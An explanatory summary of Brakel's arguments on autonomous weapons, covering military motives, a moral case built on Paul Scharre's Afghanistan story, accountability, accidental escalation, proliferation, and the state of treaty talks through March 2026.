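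Brakel began by explaining why armies want autonomous weapons. They react faster than people do, so a country whose enemy has them may feel it needs them too. They also don't need food or sleep, and sending them in place of soldiers means fewer soldiers die, which makes it easier to keep public support for a war.

Brakel's moral objection to autonomous weapons rests on a story from Paul Scharre, a weapons expert and former American soldier. Scharre was on a hill in Afghanistan when the Taliban sent a girl of about six to report on his position. The laws of war have no age limit, so she counted as a combatant and he could legally have shot her, but he felt he couldn't do it. Brakel thinks a machine that followed the rules correctly would have killed her.

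Accountability was another concern. If a soldier presses a button to launch 10,000 drones and some of them kill people who are trying to surrender, it is hard to blame the soldier for each of those deaths. It is even harder to blame someone who activated a submarine months before it killed anyone.

Brakel worried most about accidental war. He imagined American and Chinese autonomous systems facing each other in the Taiwan Strait. One mistakes a ray of sunlight for an attack and fires, the other side's systems fire back, and within seconds both countries have lost so much that their leaders almost have to retaliate. Armies can't test for this properly because they can't reproduce a real battle in advance. He also feared that terrorist groups would use cheap drones to hunt people of one ethnic group.

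Brakel took seriously the argument that autonomous weapons save soldiers' lives, but thought it relied on a fallacy. People who make it tend to assume that only their side will have the weapons, or that theirs will be the best. He expected weaker states and armed groups to gain the most. Great powers are ahead today because they can afford expensive jets and tanks, but small drones are cheap and software costs almost nothing to copy. If he is right, it is in the great powers' own interest to want limits on these weapons.

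Treaty proposals under discussion would either require meaningful human control over every weapon, or ban machines that target people and be more lenient about those that attack tanks and ships. Brakel thought the ban on targeting people would be especially useful against genocide, because a drone that can only recognise tanks can't pick out victims by their faces. The Future of Life Institute later combined the two approaches in its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), which recommends banning weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people, and restricting where and for how long armies may use the rest.

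Brakel thought a treaty would matter even if the US, Russia and China refused to sign, because it would restrain other exporters, such as Turkey, and give the great powers concepts to borrow in private deals with each other. He also cited the treaty against landmines, which the US never ratified but at the time largely followed outside the Korean peninsula. That example is weaker now because the US agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and several European countries have since left the treaty.

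On the podcast he was hopeful about the politics. More than 160 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, with only a handful against, and the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by 2026. Progress in Geneva was slower, partly because the talks work by consensus. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that in March 2026, 128 states were still discussing whether to agree on a non-binding text as a basis for later negotiations. The group's mandate was due to end that September, and the chair said progress was urgently needed.
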